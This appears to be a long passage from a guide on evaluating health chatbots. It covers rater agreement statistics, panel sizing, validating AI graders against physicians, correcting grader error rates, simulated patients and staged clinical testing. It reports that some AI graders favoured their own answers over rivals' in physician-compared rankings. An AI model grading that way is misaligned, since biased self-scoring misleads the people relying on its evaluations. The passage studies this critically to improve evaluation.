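Agreement may rise over repeated rounds because the guidelines have improved or because raters have learned what the rest of the group thinks. To find out which, an evaluator can give the final guidelines to a few raters who took no part in the discussions. If they agree well with the original raters, that is much better evidence that a second panel would reproduce the ratings than a high kappa in the fourth round.

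A study can cite QUEST without covering all of it. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a blinded study of answers about weight-loss surgery, describes its design as closely aligned with the framework. It also acknowledges that it didn't rate communication style and considered harm only indirectly, through correctness.

Two later standards help readers spot such gaps. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), known as CHART, lists what researchers should report in 12 items with 39 parts. These include who the raters were and how many took part, whether patients were involved, whether the raters knew which chatbot they were judging, and how the researchers chose the sample size. But a study can report all of this fully and still be poorly designed.

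*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a way to judge a study's design. The tool covers the questions, the reference answers, the choice of LLM answers, the raters and the outcomes. Its criteria include whether the raters were qualified to judge each quality and whether the blinding worked. Pairs of physicians with no training in the tool applied it to 16 studies and agreed on 86.1% of their judgements.

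Even a modest study can follow the full procedure. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, researchers put 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain to five chatbots. Experts rated the answers independently, and the researchers measured agreement between the experts before resolving any differences. They also published a completed CHART checklist.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

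Even 86% agreement between raters can mean very little. In an invented example, two clinicians judge 200 answers, and each calls 90% of them safe.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| **A: unsafe** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 172 answers, or 86%. But two people who labelled answers at random, and called 90% safe, would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

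κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is so low because clinician B flagged only six of the 20 answers that clinician A called unsafe, as the table shows. The health service is running the test mainly to find unsafe answers, and these two clinicians mostly disagree about which answers those are.

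The physicians who tried out the tool by Ye and colleagues had almost the same raw agreement, but their kappa was 0.70. They used the categories more evenly, so they would have agreed only about 54% of the time by chance.

Kappa can be low partly because one label is rare. If each rater calls 90% of answers safe, the raters must agree on 94.6% of answers to reach a kappa of 0.7, the example QUEST gives. Evaluators should publish the full table of ratings as well as kappa, so that readers can see how often the raters agreed about the unsafe answers.

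Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort answers into categories. When several raters mark the same answers on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from raters' strictness or inconsistency. One version ignores the difference when a rater always gives one point less than everyone else, since the ranking stays the same. A service with a pass mark needs the other version, which measures absolute agreement, because a strict rater could fail a chatbot that a lenient one would pass.

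Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when raters have judged different subsets of the answers, or when some marks are missing. It works with any number of raters and with categories, ranks or numbers. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement also depends on which systems the raters compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), raters agreed more when the comparison included only the most distinct systems. A health service choosing between two good chatbots should therefore expect less agreement than if one were good and the other bad, so its pilot should compare the chatbots on its shortlist.

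### How many raters, and how many answers

Averaging several people's marks cancels out some of their individual errors. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result is also the expected correlation between this panel's average marks and those of another panel of the same size drawn from the same pool. With a single-rater reliability of 0.4, a panel needs six raters to reach 0.8 (2.4 / 3).

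| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Adding a third rater improves reliability far more than adding a fourteenth. The table also shows that, in the many health studies that used one or two raters, other raters could easily have ranked the answers differently unless the original raters were individually very reliable.

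A pilot can supply the value of *r*. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, used a pilot with 30 drawings. Because such a small pilot gives an uncertain estimate, *PainterBench* based its calculation on the low end of the estimated range. The calculation called for eight raters to judge whether a drawing was recognisable and 12 to judge whether it was creative, and the study used 12 for both.

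Adding more raters cannot correct an error that they all share. If six surgeons have learned the same outdated advice, their average mark will be wrong, and a second panel of surgeons will reproduce it. This is a reason to recruit raters from several specialties, even if they agree a little less.

Rating more answers lets a test rule out lower rates of harm. By the rule of three, if the raters find no harmful answers among *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 300 answers the limit is 1%, which is why the earlier test of conversations about suicidal thoughts would need about that many. For a service that handles 50,000 conversations a year, 1% would mean 500 harmful answers. With the 130 answers that QUEST recommends, the limit is 2.3%.

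Doubling the number of raters doesn't lower this limit, because they would all read the same 300 answers. The limit does rise if raters miss harmful answers. If the panel notices only half of them, finding none in 300 is compatible with a true rate of 2%.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between raters and items. They resampled three large collections of ratings of unsafe or offensive text, randomly altered 30% of one simulated model's responses, and checked how many ratings it took to detect the difference. In one collection, 123 people had rated the same 350 conversations with chatbots for safety. Detecting the difference there took about 1,000 ratings (100 per conversation) when comparing the spread of ratings, and about 5,000 (40 per conversation)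 when comparing the most common rating. For social media comments, one rating per comment was enough to compare the most common ratings.

So the usual three to five raters can be too few when people's views vary and the evaluator wants to measure that variation. But 1,000 ratings at 100 per conversation cover only ten conversations, far too few for a chatbot that people will ask about everything from rashes to strokes. Pandita and colleagues also found that results look more certain than they are if the analysis ignores that the same people rate many items. When they accounted for this in the social media comments, the number of ratings needed to compare the most common ratings rose from 500 to 2,500.

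Having several people rate each answer takes time. The plan for *Qistas* (2026), a test of fairness in LLMs, has two people rate each of 7,200 answers from 12 systems. At 25 judgements an hour, that comes to 576 hours. At the same speed, six clinicians would need a combined 72 hours to judge 300 of the night-time chatbot's answers on one criterion. If that is too much, all six could rate the same 50 answers to show how well they agree, with two clinicians rating each of the other 250. A service with extra money should spend it on more answers when looking for rare harms, and on more raters when judging something subjective, such as tone.

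### How far physicians agree with one another

Even good panels don't agree perfectly, and HealthBench gives an idea of how much agreement is realistic. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two physicians guessing at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time. The actual agreement of about 78% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.37.

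Disagreement was highest in the two themes that matter most to the night-time service: asking for missing context (30.0%) and referring emergencies correctly (25.8%).

Physicians also disagree when no AI is involved. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. Agreement among the clinicians who rated LLMs' answers for MedHELM was 0.43, measured as an intraclass correlation.

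These figures limit how well any system can match a single doctor's verdict. A grader that agrees with one physician 78% of the time does about as well as another physician would. A panel's average can be more reliable than one doctor's verdict. If 0.43 is the reliability of one clinician's ratings, the average of six would reach about 0.82.

Differences in how strict the doctors were explain little of the disagreement. Which doctor gave the verdict accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. Removing the seven most unusual doctors' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few harsh raters would hardly have helped.

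Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%. This surprisingly low rate may be because the criteria for such cases ask whether the answer acknowledges the uncertainty, which is easy to check. Missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so more complete cases would help but wouldn't solve the problem. When the night-time service tests its chatbot on invented patients, it can at least show raters the full case, including what the patient never mentioned.

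Some of the disagreement may arise because individual doctors are inconsistent. When pathologists saw the same borderline biopsies a second time, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency and how much from stable differences in judgement. They consider having physicians grade the same cases again the most urgent next step.

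### Disagreement that belongs in the results

If a clinician approves an answer because they misread the dose, the evaluator should correct the error. But two clinicians may agree about a patient's risk and still disagree about whether it justifies a night in the emergency department. More training might make their ratings match, but only by imposing one view of how bad it is to miss an emergency.

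Evaluators can usually separate disagreements over values from other disagreements by asking raters to briefly explain each low mark. If the reason is a factual claim, someone can check it. If one rater assumed that the patient was pregnant and the other didn't, both can judge the case again with that detail settled. If a rater marks the same answer differently a few weeks later, the first mark was probably noise. A disagreement that remains after these checks is more likely to reflect what the raters value, especially if it follows differences in their circumstances.

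Suppose the chatbot advises people with worrying symptoms to wake a relative and ask for a lift to hospital. Ten patients who live with their families rate this advice 5 out of 5, and ten who live alone rate it 1. The average of 3 hides this split. It is also hard to reproduce, because a second panel of 20 with 15 people who live alone would give an average of 2, even if every rater was careful and consistent. The service should report each group's score separately, since those are the scores a second panel should reproduce.

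Researchers often collect three to five ratings for each item and publish only the combined result. Pandita and colleagues criticise this practice because it treats every difference of opinion as noise. Publishing the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater, lets others recalculate the results for a different mix of people. The service still has to decide what its chatbot will tell callers. In this case it may not have to choose between the groups, because the chatbot could first ask whether anyone at home can drive.

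## Using AI graders and simulated patients, and checking them

Clinicians need many hours to rate a few hundred of the night-time chatbot's answers, and their ratings apply only to the version they read. Models now change so often that a new version may arrive before the clinicians finish. For example, while Heerschap and colleagues were comparing triage tools, GPT-4o became unavailable and they had to run some of their tests with GPT-5.2.

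An AI grader, a language model that scores another system's outputs, is much faster than a physician. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a grader took 22 seconds to score a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about 10 minutes. In another study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements. Evaluators can also use a simulated user, a language model told to play the patient in a test conversation. Because these models replace people, evaluators have to check how closely the grader's scores match human judgement and how closely the simulated user behaves like a real patient.

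### How an AI grader works

The evaluator writes a prompt containing the patient's message, the chatbot's answer and a rubric, and instructs the AI grader to mark the answer on each criterion. The prompt may also include a reference answer written by a clinician. Because a grader can give the same answer different marks on different runs, the evaluator may run the grader several times and take the median mark.

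Heerschap and colleagues used GPT-5.2 this way, running it seven times for each mark. For the hybrid tool, they tried the grader with and without reference answers and measured how closely its marks tracked those of two doctors across 40 cases.

| Quality | Correlation without reference answers | Correlation with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable triage recommendation | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Enough questions asked | 0.44 | 0.63 |
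| Accurate diagnosis | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Fluency | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Brevity | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Reference answers helped most with the triage recommendation, which the grader could compare directly with the doctor's. They hardly helped with style. With only 40 cases, the fall for diagnosis could easily be due to chance.

Repeated runs can't fix a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Without reference answers, the grader gave the LLM tool an average of 4.54 out of 6 and the hybrid tool 4.24, compared with the doctors' 5.75 and 4.63. Like the doctors, it scored the LLM tool higher, but by 0.30 points instead of 1.12. The doctors knew which tool they were rating, which may explain part of the difference between their scores and the grader's.

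Clearer instructions can make AI graders more accurate. In one study that Genovese and colleagues describe, a grader's average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when researchers added examples to the prompt, and to 0.62 when they added scoring guidelines. But in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), adding five scored examples lowered one grader's agreement with physicians on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, although the same method improved grading on other tasks.

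### Preferences for position, style and length

A grader that compares two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests graders on an AI dental hygiene coach, avoids this by scoring each answer in a separate prompt. If a comparison is necessary, the evaluator can run every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice.

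Graders may also favour their own answers. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat doctors' comparisons of those three models and OpenEvidence. The graders generally agreed with the doctors about the best system but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the doctors had ranked last. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the doctors', compared with 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. These figures are rough because, with only four systems, swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking changes the correlation by 0.33.

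Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results may differ because their graders scored one answer at a time against a detailed rubric, while those in the other study chose between two answers without a rubric. Using a grader from another company is still a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work linking self-preference to how familiar the text is to the grader, and models from different companies can write alike.

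A preference for long answers is harder to establish, because a longer answer may contain more information. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so agreement with doctors doesn't rule out this bias. The evaluator can test for it by padding some answers with repetition and checking whether their marks rise.

### How HealthBench's grader compared with physicians

HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1 to compare its grader, GPT-4.1, with the physicians. The F1 score for a label combines the share of true cases that the grader finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so the grader that always chose "met" would score only about 0.44.

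GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same judgements, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Graders did less well in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan. On 52 cases that overlapped with the original physician ratings, graders working in English scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. That sample is much smaller, but it shows that a grader can match physicians across a whole benchmark and fall short on part of it.

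A grader can score higher than the physicians on this measure without having better judgement. Suppose 80% of physicians would mark a criterion as met. Two physicians chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a grader that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random physician 80% of the time. It scores higher because it never gives the minority's answer, and it would repeat any mistake that most physicians make.

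In a paper on *MAM-AI*, a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, Ren (2026) tested five graders on 6,853 of HealthBench's labelled judgements. The table shows results for three of them, and for a hypothetical grader that always returns "met", on the judgements where physicians agreed with one another.

| Grader | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" |
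|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but missed more than half of the failures. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians' share. That is a good reason if the aim is to report a score. A service looking for bad answers might prefer GPT-5, which caught more failures, if it had enough clinicians to handle the false alarms.

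Scores from different graders also cannot be compared directly. *MeditronFO* compared its own grader's HealthBench scores for one model with OpenAI's published scores for the same model. The gap varied with the type of criterion, so adding a constant could not remove it. A company may therefore report a higher HealthBench score than a rival only because it used a more lenient grader.

### Medical studies on both sides

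AI graders do best when the task is close to looking something up. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did narrow tasks such as finding where a diagnosis appeared in a list. At least 95% of what it identified was right when checked against a clinician, and it found at least 96% of what it should have. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader matched trained human raters on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, though all the answers it graded came from one model.

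Judgements about harm and empathy are harder. Genovese and colleagues describe a test of five older AI graders on answers for patients. Average accuracy was 98% for judging whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, 70% for how much harm it could cause and 49% for empathy. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because most answers belonged to the same category.

Buckley and colleagues compared AI graders with physicians on five kinds of clinical work. They counted two scores as agreeing if the scores differed by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5 or, for other rubrics, by at most 10% of the maximum score.

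| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best of three leading graders |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column overstates how well graders would do in use, because an evaluator can't know which one will be best without physicians' scores to compare them with. On diagnostic reasoning, Claude agreed with physicians only 28% of the time and GPT-5 30%. Their strictness also varied. Claude marked the published cases 17 points lower than the physicians did, but the emergency cases 4 points higher.

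Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded their agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. It can run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data can stay there. Training also improved results in *ClinConsensus*, whose own grader had an average macro F1 of 0.826 against two groups of physicians, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. But a trained grader also picks up the preferences of the panel that scored its training cases, including any bad ones.

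A grader also can't correct for a poor rubric. When PrecepTron scored GPT-5 on published cases, GPT-5 got credit in 42% of them for including the right diagnosis among ten suggestions after seeing only about 40 words. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses; physicians using the same rubric would have rewarded them too.

Combining several graders into a jury worked well in an earlier study of general questions that Genovese and colleagues describe, but medical results are less encouraging. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the jury's rankings had a correlation of −0.07 with the doctors'. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four graders judged whether answers dealt properly with uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so averaging their marks could not have corrected their leniency. That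 study used only 50 answers, and the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other.

### Validating a grader before relying on it

The health service should start by having clinicians mark a sample of its own chatbot's answers without seeing the grader's marks. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, researchers randomly chose three items for each of 53 conditions, and three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics marked all 159.

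The next step is to compare the grader with the agreement between humans. In the same study, the researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two. They accepted the grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average score. Setting a rule in advance is good practice, but the second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes a poor grader more likely to pass. Requiring the lower end of the interval to be above a set minimum would be safer.

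The measure of agreement matters too, because correlation alone would not reveal a grader that is uniformly too strict. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached human-level agreement as measured by Cohen's kappa.

A grader's overall result can hide a criterion on which it is useless, as happened with fluency in the triage comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of five graders in which even the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately. The service should also check the grader for each language and patient group, since the AI graders in the Indian project missed faults that native speakers noticed. A grader validated only on fluent English could make a chatbot look equally good for everyone even if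 it serves some patients worse.

McKinney and colleagues advise keeping the same grader throughout a study. If its developer withdraws it, the service has to repeat the validation with the replacement and rescore the old answers, or it might mistake a stricter grader for a worse chatbot. A new version of the chatbot also needs a fresh human-rated sample, because it may make mistakes that the grader hasn't been tested on. When the grader and one of the chatbots come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that chatbot's rank under a second grader.

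### Correcting the rate of unsafe answers

Validation gives two numbers that the service can use to correct the grader's results. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it leaves alone. If the true rate of unsafe answers is θ, the grader's flags come from two sources:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

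Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 12% of answers as unsafe, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. For 3,000 answers, this works out as follows.

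| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 224 | 136 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 2,584 | 2,640 |
| Total | 280 | 2,720 | 3,000 |

About 62% of the flagged answers are unsafe (224 out of 360). The correction estimates how many answers are unsafe but doesn't identify them, so clinicians still have to read the flagged answers. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the grader missed 56 unsafe ones.

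The corrected rate depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which are themselves estimates. If clinicians had rated 300 answers to measure them, about 28 would have been unsafe and 272 safe. The specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 92.4% to 97.6%, and that uncertainty alone would put the corrected rate anywhere from about 6% to 12%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. It used 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments to correct a grader's results on 65,704 pairs, and repeatedly resampled both sets of data to calculate a margin of error.

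*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms matter most when harm is rare. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, the same grader would flag about 5.8% of all answers, and 14% of those flags would be right.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is then small. With sensitivity and specificity both at 55%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. Low sensitivity can also make a bad system look good. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an automated check caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and it flagged nothing in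 one set of conversations. A result of zero from such a check therefore gives almost no information about the true rate.

Using the same correction for two chatbots assumes that the grader is equally good at spotting each one's mistakes. Suppose it flags 12% of answers from both, and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers from each. If it catches 80% of the first chatbot's mistakes but only 60% of those made by the second, whose style resembles the grader's, the true error rates are 9.3% and 12.7%. To choose between them, the service needs a human-rated sample of answers from each.

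### The Oxford team's simulated users

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users could have predicted the results of their trial, in which people using chatbots did no better than the control group. They told an LLM to play the patient and gave it a vignette and the same two questions that participants had answered. The simulated patient started a conversation with one of the trial's three chatbots and continued until the patient had answered both questions. They ran each combination of ten vignettes and three chatbots ten times, producing 300 conversations.

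| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disposition | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| At least one relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |

The simulated users did better than real people on both tasks and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of vignette and chatbot, all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people given the same pairing made different choices. Repeating each simulation therefore added little information. The reported margin of error for dispositions is 5.6 points, but it is about 18 if the ten runs in each pairing count as one result.

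Simulated users could still be useful if they struggled with the same vignettes as real people. For dispositions, the relationship was weak. Among GPT-4o users, each extra percentage point of simulated accuracy on a vignette was associated with 0.33 points more real accuracy (95% interval 0.08 to 0.58). The slopes for Llama 3 (0.31) and Command R+ (0.20) were not clearly different from zero. Since the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that real users did about 33 points better on the vignettes that simulated users got right. This gives some information about which vignettes are hard, but it is based on only ten vignettes.

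For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of which vignettes real users would fail on. A developer relying on it would also have overestimated, by at least 26 points, how many people named a relevant condition.

One likely reason is that simulated patients give information more readily and clearly than real patients do. In the triage comparison by Heerschap and colleagues, the LLM tool's simulated patient expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies. The researchers call it cooperative and articulate, and acknowledge that this helped the tool gather information. They used GPT-5.2 as the LLM tool, its simulated patient and the main grader. They repeated the grading with Claude, which again preferred the LLM tool, but they didn't try a different simulated patient.

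### Do newer simulators behave more like people?

Developers can fix some of simulated users' unrealistic habits with better prompts. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbots' safety in mental health conversations, simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers added instructions on style and on leaving if the chatbot was no longer helping. The simulated users then wrote shorter messages, and many of them ended the conversation in apparent frustration. This behaviour looks more realistic, but it doesn't show that they leave when a real patient would.

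Another approach is to train simulators on real conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) provides a framework for comparing one such simulator, UserLM, with general models prompted to play users. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a small model trained to simulate users, which scored 65.7 on an index of simulation ability, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.9 and GPT-5.5 at 64.1. Its gains came mainly from when and how it revealed information over several messages. This matters for health chatbots because people in the Oxford trial often mentioned important symptoms late or never.

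Simulated patients still differ from real ones. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with depression against human references and found differences in behaviour that earlier work had largely overlooked. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) chose GPT-4o as its simulated patient because its conversations most resembled those of three physicians playing patients. But physicians know which symptoms matter, so they are a poor model of patients who don't. The tested models showed largely the same pattern of results with a DeepSeek simulator, so the findings depend less on one simulator, although both simulators could be unrealistic in the same way.

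The evidence for newer simulators is mostly about whether they talk like people. The Oxford experiment tested whether simulated users make the same decisions as people, which is a harder test. A developer could repeat it by running a new simulator before a human trial, publishing its predictions for each vignette, and then comparing them with both the average and the spread of real users' choices. Until a simulator passes such a test, its success rate should not be used to predict what patients will do.

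### Defensible uses now

Simulated patients are already useful for finding faults. For example, one could replace a human actor and mention a headache's sudden onset only if asked. If the chatbot never asks in 20 conversations, its developer has something to fix, even if the patient's wording is unrealistic. Simulators can also make conversations harder. In *VeriSim* (2026), one medical model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.8% when simulated patients communicated less clearly. A chatbot that fails with a cooperative patient is unlikely to cope with a frightened one, but passing these tests is much weaker evidence that it will be safe for real patients.

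An AI grader can sort thousands of answers so that clinicians read the worrying ones first, and can compare each new version of the chatbot with the last. It can also estimate how often answers are unsafe, if the service corrects for the grader's errors and reports the margin of error. It should not be the only judge of whether an answer is kind or could hurt someone, and it should not decide between two chatbots with similar scores. Garcia and colleagues list burdensome validation among the drawbacks of using models as evaluators, and having people rate samples takes up some of the time the grader saves. For a test of 300 answers that the service will run once, it may be simpler to have clinicians rate them all. A grader makes more sense for a chatbot that handles 50,000 conversations a year, because clinicians could not read them all.

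## Testing with real users, in clinics and after release

An AI grader can estimate how many of the night-time chatbot's answers are unsafe, but the health service has to follow what people do next to learn whether those with emergencies reach hospital in time. Testing with patients costs more and carries more risk than testing answers, so the service should start with cheap tests that can rule out a bad chatbot before any patient uses it.

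### Six stages of evaluation

Raman and colleagues base a procedure called staged evaluation on their distinction between task assumptions and outcome assumptions. The evaluator reads the benchmark's BenchmarkCard to see where the benchmark differs from the intended use, then tests the task assumptions on real conversations. If the model still does well enough, the evaluator ranks the outcome assumptions and tests the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials. McKinney and colleagues describe similar tiers of evidence, with a silent stage in the middle, when the system runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. The service could combine the two schemes as follows.

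| Stage | What it can rule out | What must hold before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Models that misjudge emergencies even when they have all the facts | Undertriage within the agreed limit on complete vignettes |
| 2. Real queries, with no patient seeing the answers | Models that fail on vague or incomplete messages | Little loss compared with the vignettes, in every main patient group |
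| 3. User experiment with vignettes | Chatbots whose advice people misunderstand or ignore | Users choose the right care more often than a control group |
| 4. Supervised use by patients | Practical failures, and dangers common enough to appear in about 100 conversations | No unresolved safety problem |
| 5. Randomised trial | Large harms, and the hope of a large benefit if there is none | A worthwhile gain in the main outcome, with acceptable harms |
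| 6. Monitoring | Continued use of a version that has become unsafe | Results stay within fixed limits, and updates go back to an earlier stage |

The chatbots in the Oxford trial would have failed the third stage. Raman and colleagues allow a developer who fails any stage to improve the model or change the service around it, then test again. They answer the objection that this is too expensive by saying that the early tests need only a few samples from the intended setting. That is true of the second stage but not of the fifth. A tool that only drafts appointment reminders could reasonably skip the trial, but a chatbot that decides whether to send someone to hospital should not.

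A tool can also run silently for some users after launch, to provide a comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Half of the clinicians saw these alerts. For the others, the tool recorded the alerts it would have shown.

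In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many of the problems uncorrected as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda considered most of the alerts sound, so it began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they acted on alerts compared with their colleagues. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found a problem that tests before the launch had missed. The tool had become slow when many people used it at once, so its advice came too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

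### Supervised use in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, the medical interview system that earlier studies tested with actors, has reached the fourth stage. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a primary care practice. Up to five days before the visit, each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinician received a transcript.

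A physician watched every conversation live and had to interrupt if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and reviewed all the data. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in with a remark three times, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care.

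Seeing no stops in 100 conversations is compatible, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to 3%, or 1,500 stops a year for a service with 50,000 conversations a year. The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. AMIE therefore had few chances to miss an emergency, the mistake that the night-time service's patients fear most.

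AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit. If a clinician adopted one of its suggestions, AMIE would appear correct and the two would appear equally good. The researchers also switched to a faster model after 50 conversations because of delays, so the results come from two different models.

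The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved the appointments. It does show that patients will use such a system (of the 114 who started, 100 finished) and that physicians can supervise it. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces the next step, a randomised study across the US with the healthcare provider Included Health.

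### Designing a randomised trial

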